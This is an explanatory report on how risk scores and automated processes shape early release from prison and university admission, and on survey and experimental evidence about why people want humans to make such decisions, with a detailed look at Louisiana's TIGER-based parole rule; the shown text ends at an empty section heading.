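# Automated Decisions on Early Release from Prison and Entry to University: Why People Want a Human to Decide

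## Early release, course entry and the ways a computer can take part

Early release means leaving prison before the end of the full sentence. A board may grant it (parole), the prisoner may earn it through credits, or the law may fix the date in advance. Course entry is the decision to offer or refuse a person a place at a university or college. In both cases somebody has to decide about a near-stranger, largely from a file, and computers now do part of the work. That part can range from typing up the notes of a meeting to producing the outcome without anyone checking it. Whether it makes sense to insist on a human decision depends a good deal on how much the computer does.

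### Who decides, and on what grounds

About 90% of prisoners in England and Wales are released automatically, without anyone deciding whether to let them out, according to the Parole Board's *What is Parole and how does it work?* They spend the rest of their sentence in the community "on licence", which means they can be sent back to prison if they break certain conditions. The Board, an independent body that sits as a court, handles certain other cases, including those of people serving life sentences and people recalled to prison.

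The Secretary of State for Justice refers a prisoner's case to the Parole Board when it falls due; the prisoner cannot apply. The prison service assembles a dossier of hundreds or even thousands of pages. One Board member reads it and may refuse release, grant it in some cases, or send the case to an oral hearing, which takes about 16 weeks to arrange. At the hearing, a panel of one to three members questions the prisoner, the supervising officers and sometimes a psychologist. According to the Parole Board's *How we make our decisions*, members want to know what led to the offence and whether the prisoner has dealt with it. They also ask where the prisoner would live, and whether the prisoner would be honest with their supervising officer if things started to go wrong. The legal test is narrower. According to an account from the Board that Russell Webster published on a criminal justice website,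 the test is essentially whether protecting the public still requires confinement.

A prisoner who is refused release can ask the Board to reconsider within 21 days, on the ground that the decision was irrational, procedurally unfair or wrong in law. Either side can ask the Board to set aside a final release decision if relevant information never reached the panel or circumstances have since changed. The next step is judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the Board acted lawfully. Arguing that another panel might have been more lenient is not enough on any of these routes.

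University applicants go through a quicker and more opaque process. In the UK, according to *University admissions and A level attainment in 2017 and 2018*, they choose up to five courses through UCAS, the shared admissions service, before their final exams, so their forms carry grades that their teachers predict. The universities then decide, and some use interviews or tests. Selectors generally look at earlier exam results, predicted grades and school subjects, and Loughborough University's *UCAS Applications* also lists evidence of enthusiasm and commitment. The University of Exeter warns that in a year with many applicants it may be unable to make offers to everyone whose predicted grades meet its typical offer, and may then consider further academic achievements alongside the personal statement.

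A refused applicant has far less recourse than a refused prisoner. According to the University of Cambridge's *Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA)*, the Adjudicator, which is the outside body for student complaints, does not review admissions. Students' Union UCL notes an exception for former students who apply again and whose complaint concerns their earlier time there. The Adjudicator also does not review academic judgement, which the University of Oxford's *Office of the Independent Adjudicator* defines as a matter on which only an academic expert's opinion counts. People already make these decisions, and almost nobody outside the university checks them. A person can therefore have a human decision or a right of appeal without having the other.

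### Four roles for a computer

The smallest role is clerical: software records, searches or summarises, and a person or a rule makes the decision. England and Wales provided an example in October 2026, which some of the press mistook for a larger role.

Section 23 of the *Sentencing Act 2026* moves the release point for most people on standard fixed-length sentences from 40% or 50% of the sentence to one third. For a group of serious violent and sexual offences, it moves from two thirds to one half. Somebody with a 600-day sentence who would have left after 240 days now leaves after 200. Release is automatic, but an independent adjudicator can delay it by adding days for breaking prison rules. The Prison Reform Trust's guide for prisoners, *The Sentencing Act 2026* (2026), gives the new maximum as 84 extra days per incident, double the old one, with no cap on the total. The change applies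 in ten tranches by sentence length, from 1 October 2026 to 8 June 2027. The government had planned to start in September, but over the summer it delayed the scheme and excluded people serving sentences for rape, serious child sexual offences and unlawful killing. Neilson's *Early release and the progression model*, a blog post for the penal reform charity the Howard League, reports official estimates that 4,500 people will leave over the ten tranches and 1,400 will lose earlier release because of the new exclusions.

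In mid-October The National, a newspaper, reported that UK authorities were using AI to drive this scheme. It said the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, had found that a tool named Justice Transcribe was speeding up probation decisions in the early release process. The auditors' summary and press release do not support that. The summary, *Productivity improvement*, says the tool transcribes probation officers' meetings. The release, *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*, specifies meetings with people on probation, who are already in the community. Neither mentions early release. The headline figure of 450,000 hours saved a year is an estimate by the justice ministry and the prison and probation service. The tool is indirectly connected to early release because people who leave at the one-third point go under intensive supervision,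 and a short-staffed probation service needs the hours.

Prison staff calculate the release date from a fraction set in statute. In April 2026 the Ministry of Justice's *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* described this process as manual and paper-based, and promised up to £20 million to digitise it after a series of mistaken releases. The terms "automatic" and "automated" are easy to confuse here. Individual assessment, which means judging a person on the facts of their own case, including facts no formula covers, plays little part in setting these dates because Parliament removed it, not because a computer replaced it.

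Clerical help can still affect a decision, because decision-makers read what the software writes. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported concerns that social workers' use of these tools was damaging the integrity of written documents in family cases. Parole dossiers also consist of written reports, and a wrong sentence in one could do similar harm. The promised time savings need checking too. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate, report that Justice Transcribe summarised over 800,000 meetings in about eight months and reportedly halved note-taking time. But they point out that checking a tool's output also takes time, and that taking notes by hand may help an officer get to know someone.

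An advisory score, a computed score that a human decision-maker sees and may depart from, has a more direct bearing on the decision. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use OASys, a structured assessment dating from 2002 that combines their own findings with statistical estimates of reoffending. It is not AI, and a replacement is due during 2026. A parole panel can disagree with the risk assessments in front of it, but the Parole Board's *Decision Writing Guidance* requires it to explain clearly why.

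That requirement is sensible, but it also makes agreeing with a score slightly easier than disagreeing. Advisory scores may encourage automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues list overreliance among the risks of AI in probation. If officials nearly always follow a score, it is in effect the decision, whatever the rules call it. For human review to be more than a signature, the reviewer needs the authority, time and information to change the result. Time is especially scarce. The National Audit Office's *Government must actively manage plan to boost weak Probation Service performance* reports that probation practitioners adequately assessed the risk of harm in only 28% of cases in 2024, down from 60% in 2018-19, and names staff shortages and skills gaps as major causes. This makes unaided human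 assessment look poor, but it also suggests that the people who are supposed to catch a score's mistakes may be unable to do so.

Under an eligibility rule, a score or formula first determines whether anyone may consider or grant a case. Louisiana's parole law, for example, requires a low risk score. Board members there still vote, but they cannot grant parole to a prisoner whose score is too high.

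The last type is the solely automated decision, in which no human takes a meaningful part, though legal definitions differ on how much is meaningful. UK university entry has a small example. UCAS's *How do unis make their decisions?* explains that if a university has not decided by the deadline, the applicant's choice automatically becomes unsuccessful. For 2024 entry, the deadline for applications sent by 31 January was 16 May. The system refuses the applicant because the date has passed, without anyone choosing to do so, and it uses no model or estimate of merit.

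### How a risk score works

A risk score is a number or band, computed from a person's record, that estimates how likely people with similar records are to reoffend. Statisticians build one from cases whose outcome they already know. They take the records of a large number of former prisoners, note a few facts about each (age, previous convictions, type of offence) and whether a court convicted the person again within, say, two years. Then they fit a formula that gives each fact a weight. A common choice is logistic regression, which adds the weighted facts into a total *z* and turns it into a probability:

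p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose, with invented weights, that z = −1.5 + 0.25 × (previous convictions) − 0.05 × (years of age above 25). A man of 35 with six previous convictions gets z = −0.5, a probability of about 38%. With the same record at 45, he gets z = −1.0, or about 27%. If the designers label everything under 30% "low" and everything from 30% to 60% "medium", he moves from medium to low only because he is ten years older. The formula doesn't include anything he did in prison during those years. It could, but only if somebody had recorded the same information in the same way for everyone.

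The 38% figure means that about 38 in every 100 people with that record were convicted again, but it cannot show which 38. Because it counts only convictions, it misses undetected crimes and may make people whom the police watch closely look riskier than others who behave the same way. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that tools of this kind need to be revalidated as patterns of offending change, because estimates based on past cases drift away from the real rates.

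Somebody must choose a threshold to turn a probability into action. Suppose 300 of 1,000 prisoners would reoffend if released. A tool flags 60% of those 300 (180 people) and 30% of the other 700 (210 people). More than half of the 390 people it flags are false positives, meaning they would not have reoffended. It also misses 120 people who would.

Of the people the tool flags, 46% would reoffend, compared with about 20% of those it passes, so its flags give some information about risk. But it classifies only 670 of the 1,000 people correctly, while a rule that released everyone would be correct for 700. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts a needless year in prison and a new crime as equal mistakes.

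The natural response is to move the threshold. The table, which again uses invented figures, shows what might happen with the same tool and the same prisoners.

| Threshold | People flagged | Flagged, would not reoffend | Missed, would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (flags more people) | 590 | 350 | 60 |
| Original | 390 | 210 | 120 |
| Higher (flags fewer people) | 225 | 105 | 180 |

Lowering the threshold catches 60 more reoffenders but also flags 140 more people who would not have reoffended. Raising it flags 105 fewer people who would not have reoffended but misses 60 more who would. With a fixed score, moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. Reducing both requires a better score, which usually requires better information. Lowering the threshold makes sense only if missing one reoffender is considered worse than needlessly detaining about 2.3 people (140/60). Data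 cannot determine how many needless detentions are as bad as one missed reoffender, so whoever sets the threshold makes that judgment, perhaps without noticing.

The two errors also differ in how visible they are. If a released prisoner commits a crime, the newspapers may report it, but nobody sees that a prisoner who was kept inside would have been harmless. Similarly, a university's statistics show which students failed the first year, but not which rejected applicants would have passed.

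### Prediction, desert and promise

So far the question has been how well we can predict whether a prisoner will reoffend or an applicant will pass. The law of England and Wales tries to limit parole decisions to this kind of prediction. The judge sets the punishment, and the Parole Board then assesses risk. The Sentencing Academy's *Parole in England and Wales* (2023) stresses that whether the prisoner has served an appropriate time is not the Board members' concern. If prediction were all that mattered, the case for using an accurate enough score would be strong.

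But the two are hard to keep apart. Panels look for evidence that a prisoner has changed. A formula could treat change as another predictor and give weight to sobriety, since a man who has stopped drinking is presumably less likely to offend. But a prisoner who describes years of work on himself may also want somebody to judge whether the change is real and give him credit for it. Desert, meaning what a person deserves for what they did, also affects release. The exclusions of August 2026 depend on the offence and ignore any estimate of risk. A driver who killed someone by dangerous driving loses the earlier release date however unlikely they are to do it again.

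University selectors also mix forecasts with judgments of merit, and no statute forbids it. Heriot-Watt University's *Conditional and unconditional university offers explained* treats predicted grades as a sign of whether an applicant has the potential to meet the entry requirements, which is a forecast. Past grades also inform the forecast, but most applicants would say that they earned those grades and that a place is partly a reward. Enthusiasm in a personal statement is evidence of promise, but selectors may also value it apart from any effect on exam results.

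With enough cases, one can measure how often forecasts are wrong, but no later event will show whether an applicant deserved a place or whether a prisoner's remorse should have counted for more. When Exeter has more applicants with the right predicted grades than places, knowing who will pass may no longer help much, and the selectors still have to decide who should get in.

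## What surveys and experiments show people object to

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University researchers, surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 about five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, want no AI involved at all. Others would let AI assist as long as a person decides, but only 26% accept this for parole, compared with 34% for hiring.

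Even if the 54% figure is for parole, the parole answers account for fewer than nine in ten respondents, and the rest presumably had no firm opinion. People agree far more about disclosure, with 77% wanting schools to disclose when AI evaluates students and fewer than 6% disagreeing.

The monitor uses a nonprobability sample. A market research company recruited people online until it had filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. Adults therefore did not each have a known chance of selection, which statisticians need to calculate a margin of error. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the population on these characteristics and on education, internet use and type of area. Weighting can correct only for measured characteristics. If people who fill in online surveys are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, the true opposition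 is larger than reported. An error of a few points would not turn one in ten into a majority, but it could easily change which of the five decisions people resist most.

The previous year's wave, which included 1,728 New Jersey residents according to Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*, produced a similar result. ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025) reports that 7% to 9% would let AI make final decisions on parole, college admission and the rest. This is some reassurance, though if the researchers recruited people in the same way both times, any bias in the sample would affect both results.

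It is harder to know what respondents meant by "AI". By 2026, 72% of them had tried at least one major AI tool, and 48% of daily users said they were worried about the technology. But respondents may well have been thinking of chatbots, while a parole risk score is often just a weighted sum of a few facts. People who want no AI in parole may not know that panels in England and Wales already read statistical estimates of reoffending, or may not count these as AI.

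Parole also does not fit easily into one common account of when people accept AI. Commenting on a Quinnipiac University poll (2025), the business professor Tamilla Triantoro suggested that Americans resist AI in decisions about personal outcomes, such as jobs and loans. They are more open to it in policing, possibly because they see it as protecting society. A parole decision affects both public safety and one person's liberty. Judging by the monitor's figures, Americans treat it as a personal decision and are even warier of AI in parole than in hiring.

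In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) offered people a finer set of choices. They surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after it. They weighted both samples to match the adult population. The researchers first defined AI for respondents as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions, and asked them to think of systems in use today rather than film robots.

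They then considered seven decisions: spotting fake news, pricing insurance, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing job candidates to interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each, they rated how acceptable an AI decision would be and picked which of four levels of human control they thought best. The table gives the average shares across the seven decisions.

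| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human decides | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human decides, AI advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decides, a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Support for leaving AI out rose by more than seven points, while the small share in favour of AI alone hardly changed. The option in which AI decides and a human checks lost the most support. On the separate question about acceptability, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. Prisoner release, ending therapy and hiring were the least acceptable uses in both years. In 2023 about 40% wanted only humans to make high-impact decisions such as these.

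Baumann and colleagues think that news stories about ChatGPT's invented facts and biased output probably contributed to the change in opinion, although ChatGPT doesn't decide whether to release prisoners. They have no comparison group that missed the publicity, however, and 17 months passed between the surveys, so other events may have played a part. On average, two thirds of respondents in 2023 still preferred some combination of human and AI, so the figures don't support the idea that the public simply wants computers kept out.

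The Swiss question on prisoner release mentioned criminal history and behaviour in prison but did not describe how a tool would use them. An older American survey, Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), came closer to describing a real parole score. Respondents read about a program that compares people up for parole with others who have been convicted of crimes and assigns a score that helps decide whether to release them. It was acceptable to 42% of respondents and unacceptable to 56%. About half thought it would be fair to the people up for parole, the highest share for any of the four programs in the survey. About a third thought a personal finance score or a program that rates videos of job interviews would be fair to the people assessed.

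Much of the gap between that 42% and the 26% who would accept AI assistance with parole in 2026 could come from differences in wording, so it isn't good evidence that support has collapsed. Pew described a score and asked whether it was acceptable, while the Rutgers-led team asked about AI and offered several roles for it.

### Reasons in people's own words

Pew also asked people to explain their answers. Among those who found the parole score unacceptable, 26% said every person or situation is different and a program would struggle to capture this. Another 25% said such a system leaves no room for people to change, or worried that it might not have the best information. Only 12% mentioned the lack of human involvement, and 9% mentioned unfair bias or profiling.

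Since the objectors were 56% of the sample, the 12% amounts to about 7% of all respondents. Few people, then, first thought of wanting a human as such. Most of the common complaints are about misjudging the person. These complaints overlap with the wish for a human, because someone who says that every case is different may also believe that only a human could see the difference.

People raised the lack of human involvement more often when Pew asked about job applications. Pew described a program that scores résumés and forwards only those above a threshold to a manager. Among people who found this unacceptable, 36% worried that it takes the human element out of hiring, three times the share who raised the lack of human involvement over parole. One plausible reason is that the parole program supplied an advisory score, while the résumé program rejected applications without anyone reading them.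 If so, people raise this objection mainly when a program makes decisions without human review.

People who accepted the parole score also gave varied reasons. Sixteen percent thought it would be effective or would give the justice system more information, and 13% accepted it as one part of the decision. One in ten expected it to be fairer than the current system. Some (9%) liked it because it would give prisoners a second chance, while 6% liked it because it would keep dangerous people in prison.

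A short survey answer doesn't reveal much about why judging people by statistics seems wrong. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud while reading 15 invented cases. In each, a computer had decided against somebody: it refused a loan or a promotion, denied a driver the cheapest insurance, removed a passenger from an overbooked flight or froze a bank account. None of the cases involved prisons or universities. Some came without any explanation, and the rest had one of four kinds:

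- the weight of each factor in the decision
- how much each factor would have had to differ to change the result
- a similar case from the past
- statistics for people of the same age, gender or other group.

Many participants objected to judging a person by generalising from others. The paper takes its title from one who said a case was "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another thought it unfair to judge a man by comparing him with others because "he isn't the same person". This objection applies to every risk score, however accurate, because a score describes a group of people with similar records.

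Participants also found some decisions arbitrary. One did not understand why the cut-off was where it was, and called it mean. More exact figures only made her wonder why the computer was so specific. Her objection was reasonable, because two people on either side of a cut-off may hardly differ.

Others looked for facts that the computer had ignored. They suggested that a borrower who failed to repay a loan might have become terminally ill, or that a few more questions might have shown that the applicant was fine. Participants also cared about whether the person could have acted differently. They were fairly comfortable with a higher premium for somebody who drove badly, but objected to decisions that depended on gender or place of birth. One participant approved of a loan refusal that explained what income would have been enough, because it gave the man something to work towards. This standard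 is difficult for a prisoner, who can take a course or stop drinking but can't reduce the number of his previous convictions.

The last group of complaints was about indignity. Participants called the process impersonal, and one said there was "no sense of negotiation". Another remarked sarcastically that someone a computer had turned down for promotion would hardly feel like a valued employee.

Not everybody objected. Some agreed with the computer's decision because they would have reasoned the same way. One found it hard to apply words like "fair" to a machine that only does what people tell it.

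Binns and colleagues then tested the explanations online. They divided 325 people into five groups. Four groups each saw one kind of explanation, and the fifth saw none. The kind of explanation made little difference to whether people thought the process was fair or the result deserved. A separate group of 65 people saw all four kinds for the same refusal, and the explanation that cited a similar past case did worst. A bad explanation seems to stand out when people can compare it with others. A prisoner usually gets one decision at a time, so rewording the explanation may achieve little, but a university applicant with five choices could have several refusals to compare.

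The study has two gaps that matter for parole and admissions. Its participants never saw a human make the same decisions, so it cannot show that they would have objected less to a refusal from a human. A bank clerk who applies a rulebook might attract similar complaints. The study also dropped a standard question about whether the person had been able to express their views, because people found it hard to interpret for an imaginary computer decision. The ratings therefore don't measure the value of being heard, one of the main things an oral parole hearing offers.

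### If the computer gets it right

Most of these complaints would be weaker if the computer made better decisions than people do. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray ran nine studies, one of them on parole, to find out whether people would then stop objecting.

The first study, on driving, recruited 242 people online from the US and Canada. Some were told that a human driver would make life-and-death decisions in a new car, and others that a computer program would. Participants then rated whether this was appropriate, whether the human or program should decide, and whether it should be forbidden. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher means more permissible, the human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. The parole study used a different method, and again people thought it less permissible for a machine to decide than for a human.

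Bigman and Gray think people object to machines making these decisions partly because they see machines as lacking a full mind. The researchers divide mind into agency, the ability to think and plan, and experience, the ability to feel things such as pain or fear. People tend to credit machines with a little agency and almost no experience. In the parole study, these perceptions statistically accounted for part of the preference for a human over a machine.

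Later studies told participants how the decision had turned out. Even when it had turned out well, participants thought it less appropriate for a machine to have made it than for a person. People therefore do not object only because they expect machines to make mistakes. However, these scenarios came from medicine and the military, and the result may not carry over unchanged to parole boards or universities, where it may take years to see whether a decision was good.

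Giving the machine a purely advisory role reduced the aversion. Presenting it as more expert also helped, but only when the researchers made its advantage especially obvious. Describing it as more capable of feeling did not help, though it should have if, as the theory holds, people object because machines can't feel. Perhaps the participants did not believe the description, or perhaps people care less about whether a machine can feel than the theory suggests.

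### Students who thought the algorithm fairer

Students in Germany gave nearly the opposite answer about university admission. Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues (2020), in *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, surveyed 304 students at a large university in June 2019. The students read a short account of how human committees fill places on oversubscribed courses, and then learned that AI could analyse all the applicants' data and recommend whom to accept. They rated both methods from 1 to 5. AI averaged 3.42 and the committees 2.97 for the statement "The selection of applicants is fair". The gap was wider for "The procedure is unbiased", with 4.16 for AI and 2.36 for the committees.

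The larger gap does not by itself show that students liked the AI's decisions more, because a student can believe that a computer has no favourites and still dislike what it decides. On the fairness of the selection, the difference was under half a point. The AI in the description also only made recommendations, not the final decision. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that everybody prefers a human. Asked to imagine that the system had rejected them, the students leaned slightly, on average, against protesting or avoiding the university.

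The makeup of the sample may partly explain this result. The students were young, and Pew found that half of Americans under 30 thought programs could make decisions free from human bias, compared with 34% of those aged 50 and over. They also all attended one university and had chosen to take part. But they had all been admitted under the existing system, which should have made them more favorable to it, and they still rated the committees below the midpoint.

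Youth can't be the whole explanation, because students sometimes prefer humans too. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jones-Jang and colleagues in which students tended to rate human professors as fairer graders than AI. The task probably matters. German universities fill most places by school grades, and Marcinkowski and colleagues treated the application process as a technical matter. Human judgement can add little to ranking applicants by grade, but a great deal to marking an essay or deciding whether a prisoner has changed.

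The German students could also compare the AI with a human alternative. The large surveys don't describe the overworked selector or parole panel that would otherwise decide, so respondents can compare AI with an ideal human. This report discusses how good the real decision-makers are in the cases from New York and Catalonia. People who distrust the humans in charge may well prefer a machine. Esch and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can see AI as fairer when their own social group lacks representation among the human decision-makers.

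People with reason to distrust officials do not always prefer AI. In Pew's survey, 61% of black respondents thought the parole score would be unfair to prisoners, compared with 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic respondents. People who distrust the police and courts may also distrust a score that relies on police and court records.

Some people may prefer human decisions for reasons other than fairness. In the German survey, students who saw the committees as more biased were slightly more inclined to avoid a university that used AI. Marcinkowski and colleagues speculate that some hoped to benefit from a process they could influence.

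Esch and colleagues tested how much the result itself matters to people, in a study of 329 students in 39 real university courses. The students had to be matched with topics for presentations or projects, and they entered their preferences online. In some courses the lecturer claimed to make the allocation personally, and paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. In others the lecturer said an AI would do it. In fact, the same simple algorithm matched students with topics every time.

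Changing the supposed decision-maker made no difference to students' fairness ratings. The averages in the four experimental groups ranged only from 3.66 to 3.79 out of 5, and the data were about five times as likely if the supposed decision-maker had no effect as if it had one. Telling students that the process was fair did not raise their ratings either. Students who thought their own topic was more favourable tended to give higher ratings of fairness and trust.

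The stakes in this experiment, a student's presentation topic, were far lower than in a decision about release from prison. The students also rated the favourability of their topic afterwards, so those who felt well treated may have given higher ratings. Even so, the experiment suggests that some of the complaints in the interviews by Binns and colleagues may have been about the unfavourable outcome, because every decision in them went against the person. Disappointment cannot explain the opinion surveys, though, because most respondents opposed giving AI the final say even though they had nothing at stake.

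Much of this research asks people to imagine a decision, which is different from receiving one. None of the studies described here questioned prisoners who were waiting for a parole decision. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments. People tend to be more supportive where AI seems to add to human abilities, and more sceptical where it seems to replace judgement or threaten rights.

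### Eight objections to test against the cases

The evidence supports eight distinct objections. A particular system may be open to some of them and not others.

1. The score is inaccurate or biased. Better data or a better formula might answer this, and human decision-makers are open to the same complaint.
2. It judges one person by what others did. Every statistical score does this, so the thing to check is whether anybody can look beyond the score.
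3. It leaves out facts that matter, including evidence that the person has changed. A system answers this only if somebody can add a missing fact and the fact can alter the result.
4. The threshold or the weights seem arbitrary. Here it matters who chose them, and whether they gave a reason that the person affected could understand.
5. It counts things that the person cannot control, or offers no way to do better next time.
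6. Nobody listens. A hearing might meet this objection, but not if the score has already settled the result. The support for it comes mainly from interviews, since the ratings did not measure it.
7. The process is demeaning, even if the result is correct. An explanation may soften this, though the experiments give little reason to expect much from one.
8. A machine should not make moral decisions about people at all. Greater accuracy does not fully answer this, and whether the objection is justified is a question for philosophy. In practice, it requires a human being who actually decides.

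## Louisiana's parole law, which requires a low risk score

The risk score that Louisiana requires for parole comes from a system called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The tool began as a way to decide who needed help. Now a prisoner it rates as moderate or high risk cannot get parole, however well he has behaved in prison. ProPublica investigated the law with the news site Verite News, and seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to rule so many prisoners out of parole automatically.

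### How a rehabilitation tool reached the parole board

TIGER came out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who created it with the sociologist Ed Shihadeh, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to give the people at highest risk a great deal of counselling, therapy and job training. According to the grant record of the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal funding agency, the initiative was for people at medium to high risk of reoffending. The law now keeps roughly the same people from going before the parole board.

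The board began to use the TIGER score in 2018. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article promoting the project, it replaced a 13-question tool that rated the vast majority of prisoners as medium risk. Shihadeh thought those ratings were why almost nobody got out. TIGER put most prisoners towards the low-risk end, and a low score became an argument for release. Andrew Hundley, who had been sentenced to life at 15 for murder, won parole in 2016 with the help of a low score calculated specially for his hearing. LSU law students also used scores to argue for other prisoners.

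ProPublica reports that nobody intended TIGER to decide individual parole cases. That may be true of the original design, but by 2021 LSU was advertising TIGER as a guide to who should get parole. Until 2024, a prisoner with a bad score could still try to persuade the board.

### The conditions in Act 11

Act 11 of 2024 passed through the legislature in nine days. According to the bill's official history, the Louisiana Legislature's *SB5* (2024), the Senate received it on 19 February and the House passed it on 28 February by 72 votes to 31. Governor Jeff Landry, who had campaigned against early release, signed it on 5 March. The history lists 29 April as the effective date, but the legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists 1 August, as does ProPublica.

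The conditions are now in the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, a section of the state's Revised Statutes. A panel of at least three board members must agree unanimously, and it may grant parole only if the prisoner:

- has committed no major disciplinary offence in the 36 months before becoming eligible
- has completed 100 hours of pre-release classes, if the prison offers them
- has completed treatment for substance abuse, if that applies
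- has completed a literacy, basic education or job skills course, or has a high school equivalency certificate
- has "obtained a low-risk level designation" from a validated assessment that the corrections secretary has approved.

Neither TIGER nor a cut-off appears in the section. The legislature left the choice of risk-assessment tool to the secretary, so lawmakers never voted on what risk of reoffending makes a person ineligible for parole.

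Before Act 11, Louisiana prisoners could get parole without a low-risk rating. The text of the act, the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), includes the wording it replaced. Under the old wording, parole normally took a unanimous vote, but two votes out of three were enough if the prisoner met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. Act 11 made those conditions mandatory for any parole and abolished the two-vote option. As a result, a moderate-risk prisoner can no longer be paroled, even by a unanimous vote.

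The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole writes in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the law formerly required unanimity only in limited categories of cases, such as offences against police officers. But the old wording required unanimity for anyone who failed to meet even one condition on the list.

The conditions formally limit only when a panel may grant parole, but in practice they also limit who gets a hearing. The board schedules a hearing only after a prisoner has met the eligibility requirements, including the risk threshold, so a prisoner with a moderate score never appears before a panel that might have granted him parole.

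### Whom the rule reaches

The rule mainly affects people who were already in prison. A separate act from the same session, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 9* (2024), ended parole for nearly everyone who offended on or after 1 August 2024. The exceptions are mostly for people who offended as minors.

Act 11's effect on existing prisoners was easy to miss. In early 2024, the Parole Project, a charity for people leaving prison that Hundley now runs, reassured its supporters in *Our Perspective on Louisiana's 2024 Crime Special Session* (2024) that prisoners already eligible for parole would remain eligible. This proved wrong for anyone with a moderate or high risk score.

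Older prisoners, people who offended as minors and some people serving life sentences have their own routes to parole, but these also require a low-risk rating. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) extended the clean record required for these routes from 12 months to 36. In 2026 lawmakers replaced some of the repeated lists of conditions with cross-references, which the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) describes as removing duplicate wording. The low-risk condition remained, and none of the other new laws in Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a review of that year's session, changes it.

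It is unclear whether people convicted of violence against a peace officer need a low risk score. They come under a separate paragraph of the law, which requires at least five board members to be present and all of them to agree. The main list of conditions applies "except as provided" in that paragraph.

The other, newer gap comes from the 2025 act. A foreign national who faces deportation can have a special parole hearing if the governor and the local district attorney approve, unless the sentence is for a sex offence or a serious violent crime. The act sets no score condition for this hearing. Lawmakers evidently trust a panel to decide without a score when the prisoner will be leaving the country.

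### What the score counts

According to ProPublica, TIGER calculates its score from factors including a person's crimes, age at first arrest, work history, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Most of these were fixed before the current sentence began. The formula does not count courses or treatment the prisoner has completed since then, so good conduct cannot lower the score.

Bad conduct in prison may raise the score. ProPublica attributes one man's moderate rating partly to disciplinary write-ups in prison. There may also be more than one formula. The *TIGER Algorithmic Audit*, an American Civil Liberties Union project based on public records requests, lists several models, including a "Dynamic Risk Model". Specialists usually call a risk factor dynamic if it can change. The corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about its use of the tool, and prisoners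 appear to know little about it. One told the reporters that he had no idea how the scores worked.

The other four conditions depend on what people do in prison, but a prisoner who far exceeds them is still ineligible for parole if his score is moderate. Some of Pew's respondents complained that a parole score leaves no room for people to change, and that complaint applies to this rule.

The inputs may also disadvantage some groups. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that counting past employment penalises people who grew up where there were few jobs. She also pointed out that black Americans use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate as white Americans but are arrested more often because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. Black people make up nearly two thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, more than double their share of the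 state's population.

She explains how bias could get into the score. Measuring that bias would require comparing how often the score is wrong for black and white prisoners. The ACLU project set out to check whether the models treat groups equitably, but its page gives no results.

### How accurate it is

The statute requires a "validated" assessment, but the department does not have to publish the validation. According to LSU's article, TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the tool it replaced. The developers used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. They were also working on separate formulas for men and women, which they tested by ten-fold cross-validation, a method that helps guard against formulas that fit old data well but predict new cases poorly. The records are divided into ten parts, and the formula is fitted to nine and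 tested on the tenth. This is repeated until each part has been used as the test.

The 80% is hard to interpret because the article does not explain what counted as a correct prediction or where the threshold was. LSU reports that about 42% of people released in Louisiana returned to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would be right about 58% of the time. Compared with that, 62% looks only slightly better and 80% looks like a real improvement.

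Judging the law also requires knowing how many people with a moderate rating would stay out of prison if released, a figure LSU's article does not give. If they return at about the average rate, the law is denying parole to a group in which more than half would stay out.

### Two men with a moderate score

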